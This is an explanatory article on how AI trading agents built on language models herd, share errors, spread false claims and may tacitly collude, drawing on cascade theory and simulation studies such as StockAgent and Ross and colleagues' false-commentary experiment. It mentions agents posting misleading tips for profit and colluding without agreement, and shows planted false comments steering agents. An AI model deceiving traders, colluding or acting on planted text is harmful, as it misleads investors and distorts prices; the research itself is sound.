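# Market manipulation and herding when AI trading agents read each other's outputs

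## What AI trading agents are and how they read one another

An AI trading agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to decide what to buy or sell. It reads market data, news stories, company reports and social media posts. Automated trading is decades old, but earlier programs worked mostly with numbers. Some followed fixed rules, while others, known as learning algorithms, found a strategy by trial and error without a language model. AI trading agents can also write the kinds of text they read, so one agent can base its trades partly on another's commentary.

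Agents may copy one another, make the same mistake at the same moment, push a price further than the news warrants, or accept and spread false claims. They may also settle into a way of trading that keeps prices uncompetitive without any agreement to do so. But agents that read more than any person can, and are not swayed by a crowd's excitement, might bring prices closer to what assets are worth. Much depends on what the agents read, what they write and how an order changes a price.

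### One decision, start to finish

*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, divides a trading agent into perception, memory, reasoning and execution. Suppose an agent is looking at one company's shares. Its software assembles a prompt, the text that the model receives, from recent prices and trading volumes, headlines, social media posts, the agent's current holdings and perhaps notes on how earlier trades turned out. The model writes out its reasoning, then gives a decision in a fixed format. Ordinary code turns the decision into an order and sends it to a broker. The software then stores the outcome in memory, and the cycle starts again.

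Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, write a single decision as a function:

π(m, x) = (a, q, tp, sl)

Here m is the market snapshot (prices, volume and some standard indicators) and x is the text. The output is an action a (buy, sell or hold), a number of shares q, and two exit prices, tp and sl. The agent takes its profit at tp and sells automatically at sl to cap a loss. The test agent is 130 lines of code around one call to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. More elaborate designs use several models in the roles of analyst, manager and trader, and these can spend minutes on a decision, by which time the news is out of date.

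True reports, honest mistakes and fabrications all reach the model in the same form unless the builder adds a check on where the text came from.

After trading, an agent may also publish something, such as a list of its trades or an opinion about the company. This post becomes part of the public commentary, meaning the posts, analyses and stated opinions that any trader, human or machine, can read. Posting is optional, and many agents presumably never do it.

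### What the order does to the price

Most stock exchanges match trades through an order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Suppose the lowest offers to sell are 300 shares at $50.02 and 500 shares at $50.05. An agent that buys 600 shares at once takes all 300 at $50.02 and another 300 at $50.05, which raises the lowest remaining offer to $50.05. This movement is the order's price impact, measured as the price change per net share bought or sold.

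Many of the waiting offers come from market makers, firms that stand ready both to buy and to sell and that earn the gap between their two prices, the spread. Their main danger is a customer who knows more than they do. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, traces the standard account of this danger to two models from 1985. In the model of Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom, the spread compensates the market maker for losses to better-informed customers. In Albert Kyle's, an informed trader hides among noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to what the asset is worth, such as a need for cash or a hunch. The market maker sees only the total of all orders and sets the price from that:

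p = p₀ + λy

The old price is p₀, y is the number of shares bought minus the number sold, and λ (lambda) is the price impact per share. Lambda is larger when the asset's value is more uncertain. It is smaller when there is more noise trading, because each order is then less likely to carry information.

In a hypothetical example where λ is one cent per thousand shares, an agent that sells 200 shares lowers the price by a fifth of a cent, which nobody would notice. A thousand agents that each sell 200 shares together lower it by $2. The market maker in Kyle's model cannot tell that they all sold because of one mistaken post. Such heavy selling looks like informed trading, so the market maker lowers the price.

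Whether that $2 fall is an error depends on the share's fundamental value, which is what it is worth given its future payments. Nobody can observe this value directly in a real market, but in a simulation the experimenter sets it and can measure how far the price is from it. Traders who think a price is too high can sell short, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back later to return them, at a profit if the price has dropped. Short selling helps bring inflated prices down, but it also lets someone profit from false bad news.

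### Three channels between agents

One agent's output can reach another through published text. For example, agent A posts that a company's sales look weak, and agent B's software collects the post and adds it to B's prompt. This works only if B's sources include the place where A posts. Published text can include a reason along with a conclusion, and the reason may be false.

Agents can also learn about one another through prices, without any such arrangement. Every trade can move the price, and nearly every trading agent looks at prices. If agent A sells, agent B sees a slightly lower price and has to guess why. Even an agent that never reads posts gets information about other agents' behaviour this way, much as human traders always have.

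The remaining channel is sources that both agents read. Two agents with the same news feed will often make similar trades even if neither affects the other. Shared sources can also carry agents' own output indirectly. Robinhood (2026), a US broker popular with small investors, lists add-on data services for its customers' agents. One tracks emerging stories in social media chatter across thousands of US stocks, and another infers investors' mood from trading in shares and options. If agents write some of the chatter or place some of the trades, their output reaches other agents through a data product that doesn't name them as the source. An agent that avoids social media could still pick up another agent's opinion this way.

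The distinction between the channels matters because blocking one leaves the others open. If a broker stopped agents from reading forums, they would still watch the same prices.

### StockAgent's forum

The research system StockAgent has all of this on a small scale. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe it in *When AI Meets Finance (StockAgent)*. They built it to simulate investors with language models, using GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, both long since superseded. Wang and Saxena (2026) audited its safeguards, along with those of other academic designs, in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*.

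Each agent starts with between 100,000 and 5,000,000 units of currency in cash and shares, some debt, and one of four personalities: conservative, aggressive, balanced or growth-oriented. The agents trade two stocks, one established and one newly issued, both modelled on the accounts of real US companies with the names removed. A simulated day begins with loan repayments, and agents that run out of cash go bankrupt and leave. The rest decide whether to borrow. Three trading sessions follow, in which the agents take turns in a random sequence and their orders go into an order book. At the end of the day, each agent forecasts what it will do tomorrow and posts its trading tips on a bulletin board. Those posts are added to every other agent's next prompt.

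For example, a growth-oriented agent might buy the newer stock on Monday and post that evening that it looks cheap. On Tuesday, a conservative agent's prompt includes that post and a price that Monday's purchase may have raised. If one of the four quarterly reports has just come out, both agents have read that too. If the conservative agent then buys, its order alone doesn't show whether the post, the price or the report led it to buy. To find out, a researcher has to remove these inputs one at a time.

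StockAgent's agents aim to maximise the combined value of their cash and shares, so an agent that owns a stock gains when its tips persuade others to buy it. A component called the "secretary" corrects impossible actions, such as spending more cash than an agent has, but it does not check whether tips are honest.

Unlike agents in this forum, traders in real markets don't have to read everything. *Shachi* (2025), a framework for simulations of this type, includes a rebuilt StockAgent with 50 agents in which the forum is a tool, and each agent decides whether to look at past comments. The original design makes every agent read all the comments, so it can show how reading affects trades but not how much agents would read one another if they could choose.

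### Herding, shared mistakes, manipulation and collusion

Trading agents that act alike may be engaged in different kinds of conduct, and a remedy for one kind may be useless against another. Asking who observes whom, who intends what, and who gains helps distinguish these kinds.

| | Who observes whom | Who intends what | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herding | Each agent sees what others did and follows, against its own information | Each wants a good trade; nobody means to mislead | Often the early movers; latecomers lose if the crowd is wrong |
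| Correlated errors | Nobody needs to observe anybody | Nobody intends the shared mistake | Whoever trades against it |
| Manipulation | Victims see a false claim or a misleading trade | The manipulator means to mislead | The manipulator, at the victims' expense |
| Tacit collusion | Rivals watch one another's prices or trades | Each seeks profit, without any agreement | The rivals together, at the expense of those who trade with them |

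Herding means making the same trades as others because they made them. It can become an information cascade, in which every later trader ignores their own information and copies earlier actions. Correlated errors look the same on a price chart, but they come from shared models or inputs. An experimenter can tell the two apart by hiding the agents' actions from one another, which should stop herding but not correlated errors.

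The standard example of manipulation is the pump-and-dump, in which a trader buys an asset, promotes it with false or exaggerated claims, and sells it to people who believed them. Tacit collusion is harder to notice because it doesn't end in a price crash. For example, several market makers might learn that if one narrows its spread, the others do too, so they all keep their spreads wide. Everyone who trades with them then pays a little too much, possibly for years.

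Real cases will mix these. For example, a manipulator who posts one false headline may be counting on a thousand agents to make the same error. The column on intention is also hard to apply to machines. When a person tells an agent to spread a lie, the intention is plainly the person's. It is much less clear whose intention it is, if anyone's, when the owner asked only for profit and the agent began posting false tips without being told to.

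### How far deployment has gone

In 2026 several brokers began letting ordinary customers trade through AI agents. Public, a US broker, started on 31 March (Dharap, *Public Introduces AI Agents for Automated Portfolio Management*, 2026). Its agents watch the market and trade on a customer's written instructions. On 27 May Robinhood (2026) opened its platform to outside agents chosen by customers, each of which can use only the money in a dedicated account. These agents connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI programs call outside tools. On 1 June Interactive Brokers (2026) added a link to Anthropic's Claude that requires the client to approve every trade. By 28 July it was accepting nearly any AI tool that supports MCP (Interactive Brokers, 2026).

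Robinhood has published the most figures. Its customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, according to The Information, and Robinhood put the number at over 150,000 on 29 September. That is about 0.5% of its roughly 29 million customers. In the same statement, Robinhood said agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes this as agents "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day, which is probably a misreading, because a tool call can also be a request for a price or a look at a portfolio. The calls average about 200 per account per day, and few of them need to be trades.

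The September announcement also introduced an agent inside Robinhood's own app, for customers with no technical knowledge. The customer must approve each trade unless they turn that setting off. In the demonstration Roberts saw, the user chose among three models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Robinhood is offering one of the OpenAI models free until the end of the year, which gives many customers the same reason to pick it.

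Professionals have been more cautious. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports a survey in which nearly half of firms have generative AI in production but give it little autonomy. *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) describes traders who expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. Those traders have an obvious interest in that conclusion, and *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) describes large US banks assigning agents work in trading, treasury and wealth management. The two accounts can both be right, because an agent can work on a trading desk without authority to trade.

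### How much do they read each other?

Nobody outside the firms knows how much these agents trade or how much of what they read was written by other machines, and the firms may not know either. Robinhood reports how many accounts have been opened, but not how many are active, how much money the agents control, what share of orders they place or how many customers have turned approvals off. It states that it does not supervise, monitor or audit agents that customers bring from elsewhere. It can see their orders and their calls to its own tools, but an agent may have read a great deal elsewhere before placing an order. Public tells customers that its agents may draw on third-party news, articles and research, which could be written by people or machines.

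In their work on fake news, Wang and Saxena assume that thousands of agents consume the same feed under nearly identical instructions. This is reasonable given how few models and data services are available, but they did not measure it. Measuring it would require records, across many owners and brokers, that link a published post to the prompts it entered and the orders that followed.

The uncertainty varies by channel. Agents that watch prices are already exposed to one another's trades, even if those trades are still too small to matter. Agents very likely share sources too, because so many customers choose from the same few options. The clear cases of one agent trading on text another wrote have so far come from simulations like StockAgent, where the designers themselves put the posts into the prompts.

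## When it is rational to follow the crowd

Copying other traders can be rational. If they know things that a trader doesn't, their purchases and sales are evidence, which can outweigh the trader's own. *A simple model of herd behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) independently showed how people who decide one after another can all end up making the same mistake, even if each reasons correctly. This doesn't depend on excitement, so replacing people with machines would not prevent it.

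### The cascade, worked through

Suppose an asset is equally likely to turn out to be worth 100 or 0, and anyone can buy or sell one unit at a fixed price of 50. Traders act one after another. Each has a private signal, such as the result of their own research, that is right 70% of the time. Each sees earlier traders' actions but not their signals.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that the asset is worth 100 after one good signal:

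P(100 | good) = (0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.7

After one bad signal, the probability of 100 is 0.3. A good signal and a bad one cancel out, so only the difference between the number of good and bad signals matters. With d more good signals than bad, the odds in favour of 100 are (7/3)^d to 1. Two extra good signals make the odds 49 to 9, a probability of about 0.845.

The first trader buys on a good signal and sells on a bad one, so the trade reveals the signal. Suppose the first trader buys. If the second trader also has a good signal, they buy too. If the second signal is bad, the two signals cancel and the asset is worth 50 on average, which is its price. Assume that traders break such ties by following their own signal. The second trade then also reveals the second trader's signal.

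Now suppose both have bought and the third trader has a bad signal. The three signals net out to one good signal, so the asset is worth 70 on average and costs 50, and the third trader buys. The third trader would also have bought with a good signal, so the fourth trader learns nothing from this purchase. The fourth trader faces the same choice with the same evidence and also buys, as does everyone afterwards in what is now an information cascade.

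*Steering the Herd* (2025), which applies this theory to language models that influence what people learn from one another, gives the general condition for an action to reveal the signal behind it. If signals are right with probability q, the public belief, which is the probability anyone would infer from the actions so far, must be between 1 − q and q. Here the limits are 30% and 70%, and two purchases raise the public belief to 84.5%, above the upper limit.

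The chance that the first two signals are both wrong is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the chance that both are right is 0.49. In the other 42% of cases they cancel, and the next two traders start afresh. About 15.5% of cascades are therefore wrong (0.09 / 0.58). This figure depends on the rule for ties. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch have undecided people toss a coin, which makes the second purchase weaker evidence, and their formula gives about 24.7% for the same signals.

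A trader who ignored everyone else would be wrong 30% of the time, so copying helps the trader who does it, but it also keeps later traders' information from reaching anyone else. If 21 traders pooled their signals and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than 3% of the time. In a cascade, a thousand purchases may reflect only two signals. The outcome also depends on the chance order of the signals. With two good signals and two bad ones, everyone buys if the good ones come first and sells if the bad ones do.

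Cascades are also fragile. One public report of bad news, no more reliable than a single private signal, reduces the balance from two good signals to one. Traders with bad signals of their own then stop buying, however many people bought before them.

Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) point out in their survey of this research, *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, that a third trader could prevent much of the waste by acting on a bad signal. This trader would give up some expected profit but would give later traders new information. Traders who care only about their own profit have no reason to do this.

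### Why a moving price stops it

The main objection to applying this to a stock market is that the price in the example never moves. In 1998 Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky published a model in which the price adjusts after every trade. Bikhchandani and Sharma explain the result with a small example, which also works with the numbers above.

A competitive market maker sets the price at the asset's expected value given all the trades so far. After the first purchase, the price rises from 50 to 70. A second trader with a bad signal values the asset at 50 and sells, while one with a good signal values it at 84.5 and buys. After two purchases the price is 84.5, so a third trader with a bad signal, who values the asset at 70, sells. At a fixed price of 50, that trader would have joined the cascade and bought.

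The price already reflects everything the crowd's trades have revealed, so copying the crowd earns nothing on average. Each trader acts on its own signal, which is the only information the price lacks. Each trade therefore reveals something new, and no cascade starts.

Herding comes back if the market maker can't tell how much information the trades contain, for example because it doesn't know whether there has been any news. Suppose there is an 85% chance of no news, which leaves the asset worth 50, and a 15% chance of an event that has moved its value to 0 or 100. Traders with signals know that the event occurred. The market maker doesn't, and treats most purchases as noise. Experimenters have used a version in which 95% of traders are informed if there has been an event. In that version, two purchases raise the price only to about 58. A third informed trader, who knows that the first two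 buyers were probably informed as well, thinks the asset is worth about 69 even if its own signal is bad, so it buys. This herding is the most profitable choice, and it ends once the market maker realises that something has happened and the price catches up.

The other source is uncertainty about how good the traders' information is. Nobody knows how many traders have very accurate signals and how many are barely better than guessing. Poorly informed traders may then copy one another because each believes the rest are experts. The market maker sees the same run of purchases that real experts would produce. Bikhchandani and Sharma conclude that bubbles can form this way even if everyone is rational. Avery and Zemsky suggested that options and other derivatives might help, because several prices can reveal more information than a single price.

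Trading agents probably make it harder to tell how much independent information is behind a series of trades. Their owners don't publish what data the agents use, and if twenty agents buy after reading the same article, their purchases reflect only one signal. A trader who counts them as twenty separate signals will pay too much for the asset.

People also follow crowds for reasons unrelated to what the crowd knows. Bikhchandani and Sharma describe a model by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein in which fund managers copy one another to protect their reputations, because a mistake that other managers also made looks like bad luck rather than incompetence. The person who chose an AI agent or wrote its instructions may have the same motive, even though the agent itself has no career to protect.

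### If traders can read reasons

Cascades start because people see others' actions but not the information behind them. Trading agents that post commentary could reveal that information. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) compares what happens when people see only earlier actions with what happens when they also see earlier private signals. If signals are visible, evidence keeps accumulating and people eventually settle on the right choice. If they start with the wrong one, they switch once enough contrary signals have come in.

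In the fixed-price example, the third trader would still buy despite a bad signal, but could post that their own research looked poor. The fourth trader would then count two good signals and one bad. If the fourth trader's own signal was also bad, they would reach a tie and sell, so a single honest post would have stopped the cascade.

Real posts may be much less useful. The 1992 model leaves out conversation partly because actions are more credible than words. A buyer loses money if they are wrong, while someone who posts risks almost nothing and, as in StockAgent's forum, may profit from the post. Even an honest post may repeat an opinion from earlier posts, and a reader who treats it as fresh evidence then counts the same signal twice. Bikhchandani and Sharma also cite a model by V. V. Chari and Patrick Kehoe in which cascades persist even though investors can share information.

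Commentary can break a cascade if it contains new evidence, and strengthen one if it repeats a conclusion. A trading agent would need to tell the two apart, which is hard to do from the text alone.

### Professionals and language models in the same market

Researchers can't easily tell herding from shared reactions to news in trading records, but in a laboratory they control what each person knows. Cipriani and Guarino (2009), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, tested Avery and Zemsky's model on 32 employees of financial institutions in London, in four groups of eight.

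The asset was worth 0 or 100. A white signal meant that 100 was more likely, and a blue signal meant that 0 was. Signals were right 70% of the time. Participants saw the price and all earlier trades, and in every period they stated what they would do with each signal. A computer then picked one person to trade, and the price adjusted. After a run of purchases, someone who would buy with either signal is herding, and someone who would sell with either is a contrarian. Each group played eight rounds in which everyone knew that an event had moved the asset's value, so herding was never profitable. In another eight rounds, the market maker was unsure whether one had, so herding was sometimes profitable.

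In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) of the US Federal Reserve repeated the experiment with language models in place of the professionals. They used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro, and averaged the results. The prompt gave each agent the rules, the price, the trading history, and its own earlier decisions and reasons.

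| Decision | People, event certain | Models, event certain | People, event uncertain | Models, event uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows own signal | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follows one colour, doesn't trade on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Herds | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Trades against the crowd | 8.9% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Same trade on both colours, no majority to follow | 5.2% | 0% | 3.4% | 0% |
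| Doesn't trade on either colour | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Trades the wrong way on both colours | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

The human figures for herding and contrarian trading are estimates. Hansen and Lee simulated the split because the original results don't show how often buyers or sellers were in the majority. Cipriani and Guarino themselves concluded that contrarian trading disappeared when the event was uncertain.

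The models herded less than people, who rarely herded themselves. When the event was uncertain, herding was the most profitable choice in almost 40% of the professionals' decisions, but they herded in only about a tenth of those cases. People and models differed much more in how often they followed their private signal. The models also differed widely from one another. When the event was certain, Llama 3 followed its signal in 97.7% of decisions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 37.1%.

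Hansen and Lee also ran the original cascade setting, in which the price stays at 50. Herding was the best choice in 38% of decisions, but the models followed their own signals more than 99% of the time.

### Why the models didn't herd

The models' explanations suggest that they ignored the earlier decisions when valuing the asset. In one round, those decisions were buy, buy, sell, no trade, buy, buy, and the price was 61.77. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned that a blue signal meant a 30% chance that the asset would pay 100, so it should value the asset at 30 and sell. This would be right for the first trader, but given the earlier purchases, the asset was worth about 83 even with a blue signal, and the agent should have bought.

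In about 63% of the explanations, the model calculated the value from its signal alone. Hansen and Lee caution that a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its decision, but ignoring everything except the signal also explains the contrarian trades. An agent that values the asset at no more than 70 will sell at any higher price, whatever its signal. Llama 3 mentioned the market's direction more often than the other models but still followed its own signal nearly every time.

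Low herding in this experiment is therefore partly a failure to learn from others, and an owner can change it with instructions. When the models were told in the prompt each time herding was the best choice, they herded in 47% of decisions in the uncertain-event market, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Real owners won't know exactly when herding pays, but they have good reason to want agents that use the information in other people's trades.

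Herding that benefits an agent's owner may make the price less accurate. Hansen and Lee simulated 1,000 markets of 100 trades each. When all traders followed their own signals, the average gap between price and fundamental value shrank to zero. With agents that had been told when to herd, the gap closed faster in a typical market, but the average never reached zero because a few cascades started from wrong signals and stayed wrong. In the worst of these, the price was off by almost the full 100. The agents that ignored the crowd accidentally acted like Bikhchandani and Sharma's unselfish trader, giving up profit while their trades kept adding information to the price.

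The result held up when Hansen and Lee changed the personalities in the prompts, the stakes and the number of periods. It was much less stable when they changed the colours that represented good and bad news. With red for good news and green for bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded the wrong way every time. In the uncertain-event market, herding across the four models rose from zero to about 9% of decisions, more than the estimate for the professionals. Llama 3 accounted for the rise, and some of its explanations treated green as good news despite the instructions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. The colours don't affect the asset's value, so agents that react to them may also react to the wording of a headline or a post.

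### From a list of trades to a conversation

Hansen and Lee's traders see prices and trades but no commentary, so nobody gives them a reason to buy or claims to be an expert. Their private signals are also unusually clean, since each trader is told exactly how accurate its signal is and no other trader can see it. Liu, in conference comments that share the paper's title, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, asks what private information would mean for an AI model, given that almost everything it reads is public. An agent with no private information can't ignore it to follow the crowd, so the experiment's measure of herding wouldn't work for that agent.

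The four models are also old. A model that does the full calculation would herd more often when herding is profitable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most advanced of the four, made the same omission as the others, so the experiment provides no evidence of how newer models behave.

In experiments outside finance, models often conform when they can see one another's answers. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) found this on reasoning problems that models answered after interacting with other agents. In *Herd Behavior* (2025), conformity depended mainly on how an agent's confidence in its own answer compared with its confidence in its peers. The paper also found that conformity could be raised or lowered, and that the right amount helped groups work better together, as cascade theory would predict when peers have useful information.

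*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) examines systems in which each model's choice becomes an input for the others. It describes the danger of a cascade that doesn't correct itself. Social influence can produce such a cascade only if the choices feed back into what later agents see, and the outcome depends on how strong the influence is compared with independent judgement. The 1992 theory makes nearly the same comparison, between the public belief and a single private signal.

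These findings don't contradict Hansen and Lee's, because the settings differ. The tenth buyer in a market usually pays more than the first, whereas the tenth agent to copy an answer to a reasoning problem faces no such increase. In Avery and Zemsky's model, this rise in price prevents the simple cascade. Agents that trade on commentary face both a persuasive crowd and a moving price. To test the combination, researchers could add a forum to Hansen and Lee's market and have each agent state its decision for both colours before and after it reads the posts. If the posts contained no new evidence and agents still switched to buying on both colours when herding was unprofitable, the commentary would have caused herding that the price alone did not.

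## Why agents built on similar models make the same mistakes

Agents can make correlated errors without copying each other. These errors move prices more than independent errors do because they don't cancel out. If one agent values a share $5 too high and another values it $5 too low, their orders roughly offset each other. If both value it $5 too high, both buy, and the price rises above fundamental value.

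### Why a bigger crowd doesn't average the error away

Suppose N agents each estimate what a share is worth. Each estimate has a random error that averages zero and has variance σ² (the average squared error). Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between any two agents' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. The covariance of any two agents' errors is then ρσ².

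The variance of the agents' average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by N². There are N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ²:

Var(average) = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Each agent's error is partly its own and partly shared with the other agents, and averaging reduces only the part that isn't shared. As the number of agents N grows, (1 − ρ)σ²/N shrinks towards zero, but ρσ² stays the same, so the variance of the average error can't fall below ρσ² however many agents there are.

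Suppose a typical error is $10. The average of 100 agents with independent errors is typically off by $1. If the correlation between any two agents' errors (ρ) is 0.25, the average of 100 agents is typically off by about $5.07, and the average of 10,000 agents is still off by about $5.

The same result can be put as an effective number, which is how many independent agents would have an average error of the same variance:

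N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For very large N this approaches 1/ρ, so agents whose errors have a correlation of 0.25 are never worth more than four independent ones.

The effective number doesn't measure accuracy. Ten copies of an excellent model may have an effective number below two and still beat ten independent forecasters who are individually poor. The effective number also leaves out constant bias. If every agent always overvalues technology shares by $3, averaging their estimates doesn't reduce that error, whatever ρ is.

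### Ten forecasters worth 1.4

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, bet on which of two answers to a question was right. The correlation between their errors was 0.70, so the ten were equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70), or about 1.4, independent forecasters. The market's price favoured the right answer 67.6% of the time, while one copy alone was right 70.2% of the time. Accuracy hardly changed as the number of agents rose from 5 to 40.

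These agents saw the market price before they bet, so they could have been following one another. But when Begin and colleagues ran four small models separately, with no market, runs of the same model still had an average correlation of 0.68, and different models had a correlation of 0.40. The questions may have raised these figures because they tested common misconceptions, which models pick up from the same internet text.

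Forecasts of real events show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to three models from different companies: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. All three tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen. Spiro found no sign that people on the site began to share the models' errors after ChatGPT appeared, though the test was too weak to rule out a small effect.

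*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) apply the same calculation to panels of language models that judge other models' answers or label text.

| Task | Source | Models | Correlation of errors | Effective number | Limit for any number of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting on answers, copies of one small model | Begin and colleagues | 10 | 0.70 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
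| Same questions, different small models | Begin and colleagues | 10 | 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Forecasting events, models from three companies | Spiro | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Judging, nine-model panel | *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Judging, ten-model panel | *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |

The correlation varies a lot with the task and the models, so none of these figures can be applied directly to a stock market. But even at the lowest correlation, ten models are equivalent to fewer than four independent ones.

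### Where the resemblance comes from

Concern about shared algorithms is older than AI trading agents. In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that when many organisations adopt the same algorithm, the overall outcome can get worse because they all make the same errors, even if the algorithm is better than any alternative each of them has. This is known as algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a study of language models that book freight, describes later research in which models deployed independently by different organisations gave the same people the same decision. However, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg argued in 2024 that job applicants may gain on average when employers share an algorithm, since those who get offers have more of them to choose from.

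*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often more than 350 models made the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

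Part of the cause seems to be preference optimisation, a late stage of training that steers a model towards the answers that people or other models prefer. Begin and colleagues compared versions of a model from before and after this stage. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a version about nine times larger. After this stage, copies of a model spread their answers less widely and concentrate on the same preferred one. The larger version's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%, so developers have good reason to keep this stage.

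Market incentives may not stop agents from making the same mistakes, even though a trader who is right when others are wrong earns the most. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* cites experiments with games that paid players to differ from one another. People did so, while language models stayed about as alike as before.

### More capable models trade more alike

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, looked for the same effect in trading decisions. They gave 64 scenarios to seven models from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The scenarios differed in the gap between price and fundamental value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. Each model answered each scenario five times, and the researchers averaged its orders.

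They then split each order in two:

a = λG + r

Here a is the size of the order (negative for a sale), G is fundamental value minus price, and λ is how strongly the model trades on that gap. The λG term pushes the price towards fundamental value, and r is everything else in the order. Different models' r terms tend to cancel if they are unrelated, but the floor derived above applies if they are correlated. Not all of r is necessarily a mistake, because a model that buys less when volatility is high may be acting sensibly, and that reduction is part of r.

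For each of the 21 pairs of models, Ross and colleagues compared the correlation between the two models' values of r with the pair's average capability. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and with ratings from people who compare chatbots' answers. By both measures, more capable pairs had more strongly correlated values of r. Whether two models came from the same company made no detectable difference. The variance of a single model's r was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, which implies a ρ of about 0.48. At that ρ, any number of these models would be equivalent to at most about two independent traders.

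The finding about capability matches that of Kim and colleagues' much larger study, which makes it more credible. The finding about companies differs from that study's, which is probably more reliable on this point. Ross and colleagues list two models from each of four companies, so at most four of their 21 pairs could contain models from the same company, which is too few to detect a modest effect. The pairs also overlap, since each model appears in six of them, so they provide less evidence than 21 independent observations would.

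Ross and colleagues conclude that better models can make a market riskier, but their panel supports only part of this. It shows that stronger models resemble one another more, not that their shared error is larger, because the study calculated one floor, ρσ², for all seven models together. Capability may raise ρ while lowering σ². If ρ rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the floor still falls as long as σ² drops by more than a third.

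### When agreement makes prices better

Ross and colleagues also ran a simulated market for one asset. Its fundamental value began at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through and dropped to 90 after two thirds. Noise traders, who bought and sold at random, traded alongside agents that all used the same model. Each agent saw recent prices, its own holdings and an imperfect estimate of the fundamental value. After every round, the price moved in proportion to net purchases per trader.

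For all three models tested, the price stayed closer to fundamental value when agents made up a larger share of the traders. With no noise traders left, the average gap was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three on general tests but left the largest gap, because it placed smaller orders for the same mispricing.

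Similarity helps in this market because the agents all have roughly the right value and push the price towards it, so their trades don't cancel out. But the agents had an advantage, since the experimenters gave them an estimate of that value and compared them with traders who knew nothing. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) makes a harder comparison, between language models and people. It repeats a classic experiment in which buyers and sellers have to find the market price through their own bids and offers. Markets of language models settled at the competitive price less reliably than markets of people did. The models also differed substantially from one family to another, so shared training doesn't make them trade identically.

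### When every agent reads the same false commentary

In another version of the market, Ross and colleagues added eight comments to every agent's prompt in every round. In the neutral condition, the comments were generic and pointed in different directions, and the agents still kept the price closer to fundamental value than it was with noise traders alone. In the false condition, all eight comments claimed that the agents' estimate of fundamental value was 25–30% too high and told them to trade on a lower figure.

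When the comments were false, mispricing grew as agents replaced noise traders, and in a market made up entirely of agents it was five to seven times as high as in a market of only noise traders. An agent that discounts a value of 120 by 25% will sell at any price above 90, so a market full of such agents keeps the price far too low. Every order pushed the price in the right direction when the comments were neutral, but when they were false, 68% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's orders did, 54% of Haiku's and only 42% of Sonnet's.

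This was a correlated error, not herding, and using several models wouldn't have removed it, because the comments misled all three.

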